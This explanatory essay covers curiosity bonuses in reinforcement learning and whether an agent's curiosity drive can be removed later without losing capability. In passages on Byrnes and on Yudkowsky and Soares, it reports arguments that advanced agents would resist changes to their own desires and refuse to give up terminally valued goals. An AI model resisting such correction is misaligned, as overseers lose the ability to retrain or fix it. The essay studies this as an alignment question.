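# Removing the curiosity drive from capable AI agents without losing capability

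## What would it mean to remove a curiosity drive from an AI agent?

A curiosity drive is the part of an agent's design that makes information or novelty rewarding in itself. Humans and many animals seem to have one. Engineers build something similar into some artificial agents, usually as a bonus on top of the task score, because an agent that gets no reward for exploring may never discover how to do the task. Removing the drive means removing this built-in reward and, on a stricter reading, any taste for novelty the agent has learned from it.

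Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to give AI systems the motivations their designers intend, has suggested that a capable agent needs a curiosity drive early in training and can probably do without it later. Whether he is right depends partly on how learning works and partly on what "curiosity", "remove" and "capable" mean.

### How reward shapes an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

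Suppose a robot has to find a lost key in an office building. Its designers give it a reward of 1 when its gripper closes on the key and 0 at every other moment. This training signal for doing the task is called the extrinsic reward. The robot's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions, such as turning left, opening a drawer or taking the stairs, based on what its cameras show. At the start of training, the policy is close to random.

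A reward that comes only at the end gives little guidance about the thousand moves before it. Many agents therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward they can expect from a given situation onward. A situation can bring little reward at once and still have a high value, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, if it usually leads to situations that bring more. The corridor outside the lost-property office is like that. Researchers often write value as

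V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where s is the present situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the coming steps, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a spot from which the robot is sure to grasp the key on its eleventh step has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In a common method of learning these values, the robot compares its old estimate after each step with the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the place where it now stands, and moves the old estimate toward that figure. Over many searches the 1 at the key spreads backward to the drawer, the office and the corridor.

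But the robot has to find the key at least once before there is anything to spread. In a building with several hundred drawers, it may never find the key by moving at random. Researchers call this problem sparse reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, describes it as a standard reason to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent's own learning system generates whatever the task. For example, the robot might get a small reward for each room it has not entered before. An intrinsic reward for novelty, surprise or learning becomes a curiosity bonus when designers add it to the extrinsic reward. The bonus weight, λ, sets how much the bonus counts, and setting it to zero turns the bonus off.

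Roboticists still use such bonuses. *Venture* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, adds a novelty reward to the task reward and keeps it on even after the robot has solved the task. Its developers set the weight so that the average novelty reward from one attempt is a tenth of the reward for one success, which means a robot loses reward if it gives up successes for novelty. This balance is sensitive to the starting values of the statistics that measure novelty. When the developers replayed recorded behaviour, the novelty reward soon fell to 4 or 5 percent of the reward for a success, but with different starting values it was 2.3 to 2.9 times that reward, so a robot would have earned more by seeking novelty than by completing the task.

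Engineers have a reason to remove the bonus eventually, even if they aren't worried about advanced AI. A bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and if it persists, it may bias the trained policy away from the best solution, according to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Curiosity as a value, a drive and a behaviour

People who say that an AI must be curious to learn may mean different things. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, distinguishes three of them in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. Humans value curiosity for its own sake, as part of what makes life fun. They also have an evolved drive that produces certain useful behaviour. The third is the behaviour itself, which is noticing a surprise and looking into it until it is explained. Soares grants that an effective AI will need the behaviour,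 but he denies that it must therefore value curiosity as an end. He makes the same point about survival. A machine sent to fetch coffee can avoid trucks without fearing death, because it has worked out that a wrecked machine fetches no coffee. He does not rule out that an AI will develop something like a human drive anyway, but he denies that needing the behaviour proves it will.

In most artificial agents the counterpart of the evolved drive is the curiosity bonus. An agent that has learned to want new information as an end in itself has terminal curiosity. One that gathers information only because it helps to reach some other goal is engaged in instrumental information-seeking. ("Want" is shorthand here for what the agent's learned values steer it toward, and implies nothing about feelings.)

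The key robot can act curious without having terminal curiosity. Suppose the key is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, and each room takes five minutes to search. Going from door to door takes four and a half searches on average, or 22.5 minutes. The cleaners keep a log at the reception desk of where they left lost items, and it takes two minutes to read. A robot whose only goal is to get the key quickly will read the log first, because reading it and then searching one room takes only seven minutes. This might look like curiosity. But the robot will skip the log if somebody gives it the room number at the start, and once it has the key it will pass the other seven rooms without looking in, whereas a robot with terminal curiosity would still have a reason to look.

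The drive can also exist without the useful behaviour. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display dark from then on. If the agent plays with the display instead, it keeps producing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

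Inspecting is strictly the better experiment. The agent could use the inspection record to simulate everything that play would have shown, while no amount of play can settle the startup question, because an alarm that has stayed silent may still ring. Yet under a common bonus for rarely seen observations, every highest-scoring policy skips the inspection in runs of at least 64 steps. A reward for surprising observations leads to the same choice. The display keeps producing reward even though the agent can learn nothing from it. The proof covers only policies that maximise these rewards exactly, so it doesn't show how much a real agent learns during training. The bonuses may still be useful in practice, but they cannot guarantee that the agent investigates what matters.

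### Where the drive sits

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes the reward function, the code that computes the reward, as a tiny part of an agent's source code with an enormous influence on what the agent does. If a board-game program gets +1 for losing and −1 for winning, the same training that would have made it a champion makes it superb at losing. A curiosity bonus is just as easy to edit, by setting its weight λ to zero, but that doesn't by itself undo what the agent has already learned from the bonus.

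Suppose months of bonuses have taught the key robot to value any unopened door at 0.5, purely for its novelty, and its designers then end the bonus by setting λ to zero. The estimate is still 0.5 at first, so the robot still turns aside for doors. If it keeps learning, the estimate shrinks because each new door brings less reward than predicted. If each door lowers the estimate by a tenth of its current value, it falls to about 0.17 after ten doors. But if the designers stopped all learning when they cut the bonus, the estimate stays at 0.5 permanently. The policy can also retain a habit of turning toward doors.

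A more capable agent could also hold the drive as a goal that it can state and plan for, such as knowing what is in every room of the building. Byrnes distinguishes explicit goals of this kind from innate drives. People aren't born with a drive to get out of debt, for example, but form that goal through their drives and what they have learned about the world. Once formed, a goal can diverge from the reward that helped form it. Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that an agent weighing a far-sighted plan generally consults its learned value function, and that the reward function applies only after the agent has acted. For example, a person may refuse to try a highly addictive drug because their value function rates it as bad, even though their brain's reward function would rate it as good. Similarly, a robot that plans to see every room could keep planning to do so after the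 bonus is removed.

An agent with an explicit goal of exploring might try to protect that goal. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes expects advanced agents, as a strong default, to try to prevent changes to their own desires, for instance by avoiding experiences that would alter them, much as he avoids cigarettes so as not to become addicted. No office robot does this, but in the agents Byrnes has in mind, a stated goal could be harder to remove than a habit.

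The same essay distinguishes learning that updates the agent's picture of the world from learning that updates its desires in light of reward. Talk of switching off curiosity can blur the two. A person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a fact but no new desire. Byrnes thinks an advanced agent must keep learning about the world to get anything important done, and removing a curiosity drive does not stop it from learning. The key robot without its bonus still updates its map whenever it enters a room, though it may enter fewer rooms.

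An engineer who reports having removed the curiosity drive could mean that the reward code no longer contains it, that the robot no longer turns aside for doors, or that the robot no longer makes plans to seek novelty for its own sake. Checking the code can confirm only the first of these claims.

### Byrnes's suggestion and the man in the fire

Byrnes considers a hypothetical AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can invent technologies and carry out complex projects) that learns by reinforcement in roughly the way he believes the brain does. He calls the need for curiosity a bootstrapping issue. At the start of training, the agent knows nothing about the world or itself, so it can't tell which information is worth having, and its reward has to include something that makes it look. Later, when the agent is trying to invent a better solar cell, it may seek new facts and surprises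 because it has learned from experience that doing so helps it invent things. He thinks the innate drive is probably unnecessary by then. He offers this as a plausible argument and reports no experiment.

Byrnes wants the drive removed because it competes with what people want from the AI. In an online exchange, another commenter had argued that an AI sent to save someone from a burning house should be curious enough to consider every option. Byrnes replied that if he were in the house, he would not want an AI that cared about his welfare but was also so curious about how people behave when they are on fire that it felt torn about whether to save him. An AI that simply wanted him alive would also consider every option.

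The problem in the burning house example is terminal curiosity, meaning that the agent seeks information for its own sake. Setting the weight of the curiosity bonus to zero helps only to the extent that the agent's learned goal of seeking information also fades. It therefore matters whether the drive is only in the reward or also in the goals the agent has learned.

Byrnes still says that a curiosity drive on its own "makes misalignment worse, not better". But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he speculates that a similar drive, an innate delight in understanding, could combine with human-like social drives and develop into a stable pride in being honest and clear. If he is right, a designer might hesitate to remove the curiosity drive entirely.

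### Two tests of capability

"Without losing capability" also needs pinning down, because an agent can keep what it knows and still lose the means to learn more.

One test is performance on tasks the agent has already learned. Researchers can send the key robot through buildings it knows, before and after the removal, and compare how many keys it finds and how fast. They should count only extrinsic reward, since removing the bonus automatically lowers total reward. The other test is the ability to learn new tasks. Researchers can put the robot and a copy that still has its bonus in an unfamiliar building, and compare how long each takes to reach the same success rate. A robot that has learned to head straight for the lost-property office may do well in familiar buildings, and may even save time because it no longer stops at doors. But it may never succeed in a building with no such office,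 where the key is in a basement it has no reason to enter.

Byrnes's suggestion depends heavily on the learning test, because inventing a new kind of solar cell is not a task the agent has already learned. Quick learning is also central to what he means by general intelligence. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he notes that a person can learn to drive with minimal instruction and about a week of practice. One reader replied that most of this speed comes from evolution, years of everyday experience and roads designed around human drivers, and that the reward function is probably not the main cause. If the reader is right, background knowledge could largely substitute for the drive that helps a beginner learn. A fair test would then have to compare agents that have equal knowledge and differ only in the drive.

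What forms does a curiosity bonus take, and how does each affect the agent? Can an agent judge which information is worth having if it gets no reward for information itself? When researchers remove the bonus, does the agent keep scoring as well and continue to learn? How often does a bonus produce terminal curiosity, and how much harm could that do? Which methods change the agent's learned values and goals as well as its reward code, and does it matter whether designers use them early or late? Agents built on language models start from an enormous amount of human writing instead of from nothing, and may have no such drive to remove.

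## How is curiosity built into a learning agent?

Written as a formula, the reward that a curious agent usually receives at each step is

total reward = extrinsic reward + λ × curiosity bonus

The agent then learns from the total as it would from any other reward. If λ is 0.01 and the key robot opens a door onto a room worth a bonus of 1, it receives 0.01, a hundredth of what it gets for the key. Many papers write β or η for the weight, and some shrink it during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* also interprets maximising the sum as scoring as highly as possible while doing at least a set amount of exploring. Under this interpretation, λ is how much task reward one unit of exploration is worth.

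Most agents learn a single value function from the sum of task rewards and curiosity bonuses, but some keep the two separate. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave a game-playing agent one value function for the game's rewards and another for the bonuses, and added the two estimates together. This let them treat the end of a game differently in each. The curiosity estimate continues past "game over", because a player who risks her last life on a jump to a secret room can still make discoveries in the next game. The task estimate stops there, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy early reward, lose on purpose and start again. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fuller separation, in which one policy gathers experience and learns only from bonuses, while a second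 learns the task and need never receive a bonus.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends only on how often the agent has been in a situation:

bonus = 1/√N(s)

N(s) is the number of visits to situation s, including the present one. The program keeps these counts in a table and sets the bonus to one over the square root of N(s). The key robot earns a bonus of 1 on its first visit to a room, 0.5 on its fourth and 0.1 on its hundredth. With λ at 0.01, the hundredth visit adds only 0.001 to its reward, so a one-in-five-hundred chance of finding the key elsewhere is worth more.

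The square root comes from statistics. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent's uncertainty about what an action does shrinks as one over the square root of the number of times it has tried the action. A bonus that shrinks at the same rate guarantees a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. A bonus of 1/N would shrink faster, to 0.01 on the hundredth visit. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no bonus that shrinks this fast can provide such a guarantee, because the agent may stop exploring before it has found the best policy.

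Counting works well when there are few situations. But a robot's camera almost never produces the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which they compute in three steps:

1. A model that has learned from all earlier images gives the new image a probability, ρ.
2. The model learns from the new image once and gives it a second probability, ρ′.
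3. The learning system works out how many earlier sightings would explain a rise of that size: N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If one more sighting raises the probability from 4 to 5 percent, the pseudo-count is 3.8. If it raises the probability only to 4.01 percent, the pseudo-count is about 384. As before, the bonus is roughly one over the square root of the pseudo-count.

Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with further crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It was only a fraction of the true count, so it measures relative familiarity better than it measures the number of visits. With the bonus, their agent reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a treasure-hunting game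 with rewards so far apart that most earlier agents scored close to zero.

### Rewarding surprise

A second family of bonuses is based on prediction error. The agent learns a forward model, which predicts the next situation from the current one and an action, and the bonus grows with the error in that prediction.

Predicting every pixel of a camera image is a poor way to do this. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict where each leaf will be, so it would remain curious about the leaves indefinitely, although they make no difference to it. The researchers wanted a bonus that responds to things the agent controls and to things that can affect it, such as another driver's car, and ignores everything else. Their intrinsic curiosity module works as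 follows:

1. An encoder turns each image s into a short list of numbers, its features φ(s).
2. An inverse model receives the features from before and after an action and predicts which action the agent took. The encoder trains together with this model, so it learns to keep whatever reveals the action and has no reason to keep anything else.
3. A forward model predicts the next features from the present features and the action.
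4. The bonus is half the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, times a scaling factor η: bonus = (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖².

For example, if there are two features and the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.9) but the next image gives (0.6, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The bonus is η/2 times that distance, or 0.125 when η is 1. The forward model then learns from its error, so the bonus for the same event is smaller next time.

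To test the method, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the agent's view of a 3-D maze with random noise. The agent still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. But features that reveal the agent's own actions may leave out something important that the agent cannot immediately affect, which could include the other driver's car.

The same experiments show what can happen when a bonus runs out. The researchers trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* on curiosity alone, with no reward from the game. When they ran the policy from the first level unchanged on the third, it covered an average distance of 319. After further curiosity-only training on the third level, the average fell to 97.5. The agent had reached an obstacle it could not pass and already knew everything leading up to it, so its bonus fell almost to zero. With no other reward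 to sustain the behaviour it had learned, its policy slowly degenerated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

### Agents trained on curiosity alone

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward was a curiosity bonus, the prediction error of a forward model. The 54 simulated environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player *Pong*, two robot-control tasks and two 3-D mazes. The researchers compared four ways of representing images: raw pixels, the output of a random network, the output of a network trained to compress images, and inverse-model features like those of the 2017 method. They used game scores to evaluate the agents but not to train them.

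They also withheld the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal what the agent is meant to do. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent that gets +1 for every moment it stays alive will score well without any curiosity. Without the signal, losing a game only returned the agent to the start, which it had seen many times and could predict well. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because starting again gave them little curiosity reward.

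The curious agents collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games with inverse-model features and in 70 percent with random features. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks became more complicated as the agent knocked more of them out, so seeking surprise also earned points.

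Beating a random player is a weak test of skill, and some curious agents did worse than random. In *Pong*, the agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising bounces instead of points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the game software malfunctioned.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did so well because designers lay out games so that players see new things as they progress. If they are right, the results are little evidence of how curiosity would do on tasks that nobody has arranged in this way. In the key robot's building, for example, an unfamiliar room is no more likely to be on the way to the key than a familiar one.

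The researchers also looked for a known weakness of prediction-error bonuses by putting a television in one of the mazes and giving agents an extra action that changed the channel at random. These agents did receive a reward for reaching the goal, but the television drastically slowed their learning. Some still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

### The noisy TV problem

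The television is a problem because its next picture stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. A prediction-error bonus responds to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself and remains however much data the agent collects.

Suppose one pixel on a screen is black (0) or white (1) at random. A forward model that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 0.5. With practice it learns to predict 0.5, which reduces the error to 0.25, the lowest possible. A lamp with a switch stands beside the screen. After a few presses the model predicts the lamp perfectly, and the bonus for it is zero. Once the agent has learned everything else in the room, it is drawn most strongly to the screen.

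The same thing can happen without a television. In the experiments for *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the Atari software sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so it kept earning a bonus there. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for an agent with a different bonus.

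A curious agent can get stuck on something hard to predict even if it isn't random. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, describe a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but their swinging is so hard to predict that the arm could keep playing with them and ignore every other object. Learned features don't fully solve the problem. They can filter out a television that plays by itself, but they fail if the agent holds the remote control, because its own actions then change the picture.

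Count-based bonuses can fail in a similar way. If the agent counts every frame of static as a new situation, every frame earns the first-visit bonus.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, is the method that scored 8,152. It gives the agent a prediction problem with no chance in it:

1. Engineers create a neural network with random weights, called the target, and never train it. It turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x). The numbers mean nothing, but the same image always produces the same ones.
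2. A second network, the predictor, trains on the images the agent has seen and learns to reproduce the target's numbers.
3. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs: bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The predictor's error is high on unfamiliar kinds of image and falls with practice, so it works as a rough measure of novelty. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit. The predictor's error on new examples of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training images rose. *RLeXplore* (2024), a software library of curiosity bonuses, groups RND with the counting methods for a similar reason.

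RND reduces the television problem but doesn't eliminate it. The predictor no longer has to guess the next frame, but it still has to learn the target network's output for many different frames of static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) lists RND among the methods that need massive amounts of data before they filter out noise reliably.

The curiosity bonus disappears as the predictor improves. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) treats this as a serious drawback because the agent then loses its incentive to explore. A designer who wants curiosity to end after training might welcome this. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), a variant of RND, replaces the target's fixed output with random draws from a normal distribution, which lets its developers calculate how the bonus will converge.

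The RND bonus fades faster in some places than in others. Once the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the rewards it knew how to get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suspect that danger attracted the agent because dangerous moments are hard to reach and survive, so they were rare in its past experience and still earned a bonus. An agent can therefore have a strong incentive to do something unusual and risky even when its average bonus is close to zero.

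### Information gain and disagreement

Another approach is to reward the agent for what an observation teaches it. An agent that holds probabilities for several possibilities can compare them before and after an observation. The information gain is

information gain = Σ p_after × log₂(p_after / p_before)

where the sum runs over the possibilities. Before the key robot reads the cleaners' log, each of the eight rooms has a probability of 1/8. Afterwards one room has a probability of 1, so the gain is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the robot reads the log again, it gains nothing. It also gains nothing from watching static, which is unpredictable but tells it nothing about where the key is.

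In practice the possibilities are usually different settings of the agent's model of the world. Updating the probabilities of millions of settings after every step is expensive, and the agent learns what an action was worth only after taking it. A cheaper method is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Pathak and colleagues used five in their 2019 experiments:

1. Each model starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience.
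2. For each possible action, every model predicts what will happen next.
3. The bonus is the variance of the predictions, which is their average squared distance from their mean: bonus = (1/5) Σ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖².

Suppose the robot has never tried a switch. Three models predict that the lamp will stay off (0) and two that it will come on (1). The mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.24. After a few presses, all five models predict 1 and the bonus is zero. For the random pixel, all five eventually predict 0.5, so the bonus for watching it also falls to zero, while a prediction-error bonus would remain at 0.25. The agent can also work out the disagreement bonus before it acts, because the calculation doesn't use the actual outcome.

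If the models predict probabilities, the learning system can calculate the expected information gain from their disagreement. It averages the models' predictions, measures the uncertainty of this average, and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. Suppose one model gives a 100% probability that a door is locked and another gives 0%. The average is 50%, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the individual predictions have none, so trying the door should provide 1 bit of information. If both models give a 50% probability that a coin will land heads, the average has 1 bit of uncertainty but so does each prediction, so the expected gain is zero.

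*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) tested a related bonus in mazes. This bonus measures how much an observation changes the agent's internal estimate of its situation. Unpredictable observations hindered agents with a prediction-error bonus, but agents with the new bonus were resilient to them.

### Learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early researcher on artificial curiosity, proposed in 1991 that agents should get a reward for improving their predictions. If eₙ is the error before an agent learns from an observation and eₙ₊₁ is the error afterwards, then

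learning progress = eₙ − eₙ₊₁

This bonus gives an agent no reason to stay with things it has mastered or cannot learn. The agent earns a bonus while its model of the random pixel improves from an error of 0.5 to 0.25, and nothing after that. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues used such measured improvement to guide learning. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot dog from that work which moved on by itself to progressively harder situations.

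Learning progress was difficult to measure in complex environments. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that no computationally feasible method existed. Hou and colleagues now offer one, which uses two networks. The first predicts the next observation. The second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

bonus = expected log error before the update − actual log error after it

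If the second network estimates the old error at 0.8 and the new error is 0.4, the bonus is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The bonus depends on the ratio of the two errors, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 gives the same bonus, and the bonus can stay high even as the errors become tiny.

Hou and colleagues prove that comparing the current model with any single saved earlier version can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, their own bonus is zero exactly when the agent has gained no information. Agents that used it explored more of a noisy 3-D maze and scored higher in noisy Atari games than agents with competing bonuses. The researchers still call exploration around noisy televisions an open problem.

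### Which bonuses fade by themselves

A prediction-error bonus is the least certain to fade. It falls to zero only if the agent's model can predict everything, and otherwise levels off at the remaining error. Count bonuses fade at a known rate if the agent keeps returning to situations it can recognise. The random network distillation (RND) bonus fades as the predictor network learns to match the target network's output. Bonuses for disagreement, information gain and learning progress can fade even when the agent is watching a television that shows random images, because they depend on what is left to learn.

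*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that an information-gain bonus converges to zero as the agent collects data, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve and that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the truth. For any given policy, the values calculated with the bonus therefore converge to the values of the original task, so in the long run the bonus no longer biases the agent's goal.

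The researchers compared three bonuses in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. They made the car's movements more random at high speeds and near the valley floor. As the agent's models improved, expected information gain fell toward zero, while prediction error and the models' overall uncertainty levelled off well above it. Agents that planned ahead with the information-gain bonus solved the task in 18 of 20 runs, each in under 1,000 steps, while those that planned with overall uncertainty solved it in 8 runs.

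Convergence can be slow. The researchers derive a rate for one class of models, which depends on how many numbers describe the agent's situation and action and how smoothly outcomes vary with them. If outcomes are moderately smooth, the agent needs 8 times as much data to halve the bonus with 2 numbers, and 128 times as much with 10. These figures assume that the agent collects its data passively, and an agent that chooses what to observe may do better.

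A bonus can also fade too soon. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for models that estimate how common each situation is, information gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, which is too fast for the square-root bonus's guarantee to apply. A designer who chooses a bonus because it fades quickly may therefore get an agent that stops exploring before it finds the best policy.

In both of their 2018 studies, Burda and colleagues kept the bonus on a consistent scale by dividing it by a running measure of how much bonus rewards vary. If such a divisor shrinks as fast as the bonus, the agent's reward for novelty will hardly fade.

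A bonus that has faded to zero is still part of the agent's design. Once the key robot has learned all it can about one building, its information gain there is zero. But λ is unchanged, so the bonus returns as soon as the robot enters a new building. The convergence proof also concerns the correct values of situations, which the robot's own estimates can lag behind, as its estimate for unopened doors did.

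Human curiosity has a similar pattern. Ady and colleagues point out that a person's curiosity about a particular question ends when they find the answer, and they argue that curious machines should work this way too. Their example is a reader who finishes a novel and doesn't want to reread it, but goes straight back to the bookshop for another. They built a simple simulated agent that behaves in much the same way. Its curiosity ends each time it reaches what it was looking for, but it learns to increasingly prefer the place that makes it curious.

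## Can an agent seek information well without being curious?

An agent that doesn't value novelty for its own sake can still have a reason to try new things, because what it learns may help it earn more reward later. Byrnes's suggestion depends on whether that reason can replace a curiosity drive. In a small enough problem, we can answer this with simple arithmetic.

### What information is worth

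Suppose an agent can pull either of two levers. It knows that the first always gives a reward of 55. It has never tried the second, which either always gives 90 or always gives 20. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the higher reward, so it expects 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 = 48 from the second lever, 7 less than from the first.

With ten pulls left, the agent can collect 550 by staying with the first lever. If it tries the second lever first, it expects 48 from that pull and then knows which lever is better. It has a 40% chance of staying with the second lever at 90 per pull and a 60% chance of returning to the first at 55, so it expects an average of 69 from each of the remaining nine pulls and a total of 48 + 9 × 69 = 669. An agent that only maximizes expected reward will therefore explore.

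With one pull left, the same agent takes the 55. It would still learn something from the second lever, but would have no pulls left to use the knowledge. Two pulls are enough to make exploring worthwhile, with an expected total of 117 compared with 110 for taking the 55 twice.

A bonus for trying something new doesn't help an agent that plans this well, and sometimes makes it do worse. Suppose the bonus is 10. With one pull left, the agent values the second lever at 48 + 10 = 58, so it pulls that lever and its designers lose 7 on average. With more pulls left, the bonus makes no difference, because the agent would have explored anyway.

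The general quantity behind these choices is the value of information:

value of information = expected reward of the best choice after learning − expected reward of the best choice now

For a single pull, this is 69 − 55 = 14. If someone offers to reveal what the second lever pays before the agent's last pull, the agent should give at most 14 for the answer. Before the first of ten pulls, it should give at most 21, because it would expect 10 × 69 = 690 with the answer and can already expect 669 by trying the lever itself. It should give nothing to learn how old the levers are, since the answer could not change which one it pulls.

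A curiosity bonus has no such connection to the agent's choices, and better planning does not supply one. It only makes the agent better at finding surprises. In Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine, an agent rewarded for surprise still prefers the random display to the inspection, even when it gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present.

### Why agents need shortcuts

The levers are easy because the agent has only one thing to find out. If the key robot has to search 300 drawers, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of opened and unopened drawers. A planner that treated each combination as a separate situation could never finish. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012) explain in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that exact planning has to consider every belief the agent might come to hold as well as every place it might be.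 The set of possible beliefs is often infinite, and the agent may never hold the same belief twice.

A common shortcut is to plan as if the agent will learn nothing more. The planner uses its current averages for the whole plan and updates them only after acting. Such an agent compares 48 with 55 and never pulls the second lever, even with ten pulls left, so it misses an expected gain of 119.

Sorg and colleagues correct the shortcut by adding a bonus proportional to the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs, which measures how widely the possibilities spread around their average. For the second lever, the standard deviation is about 34. A bonus of half that would raise the lever's apparent value from 48 to 65, so the agent would try it. After one pull, the agent would know the payoff, and the bonus for that lever would be zero. The researchers prove that, with high probability, a version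 of their agent acts close to optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

The bonus here approximates the value of information with little computation. It depends on how uncertain the agent is but not on how many pulls remain, so the agent would try the second lever even on its last pull. Without the bonus, this short-sighted planner loses 119 over ten pulls, while a planner that looks ahead loses nothing and may gain 7.

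### Why a capable agent might not need the drive

Byrnes compares a capable agent, such as one trying to invent a better solar cell, to a person reading a dull book. He has sometimes read very boring books because he expected them to help with something he really wanted to do. Curiosity didn't help him keep reading, since almost anything else would have been more interesting. The agent could likewise look for surprises because it expects them to help it invent the solar cell.

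The commenter who wanted a curious rescuer in the burning house still objected that situations change, and an AI without curiosity might fail to notice a fire hose or the heat of the floor. Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs an innate drive to protect its queen, or it will be careless with the queen in unfamiliar positions. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays very well without such a drive. It can learn from experience when losing the queen is bad. Byrnes added that if people can see that an AI is not updating its decisions enough, a sufficiently smart and self-aware AI can see this too and correct it.

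The analogy is weaker for information than for queens. A chess program that throws away its queen usually loses the game and learns from the loss. An agent that doesn't open a drawer never finds out what was inside, so its experience may not show that it made a mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general argument in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a mind that takes no delight in discovery could still seek information by estimating what the information is worth and acting on the estimate. They compare offering such a mind human curiosity to offering people a pill that makes them love opening car doors. People already open car doors when they want to drive somewhere, and someone who took the pill might stand in the street opening and closing the door.

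They also explain when an agent should stop exploring. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat cheesecake, the tastier the better. It might use up a galaxy testing recipes and never make the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would switch to the best recipe it had found and make nothing else forever. It would not get bored, because nothing in its goals favours variety.

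Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. Another of their arguments limits this prediction to an AI that treats its curiosity as a tool. They hold that an AI that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same logic, an AI that values curiosity for its own sake would refuse to give it up, because it would then discover less. They also grant that an AI rewarded for random exploration early in training might develop its own instincts and desires about information.

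In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, doubts that many machines would need curiosity. Branwen argues that curiosity is useful only if the world holds surprises worth finding and the agent can use what it finds, remember it, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of exploring. A kitten meets these conditions and has to learn to hunt through play because it cannot inherit an adult cat's skills. A robot cat, however, could start with a copy of a fully trained network and share its experience with every other robot cat.

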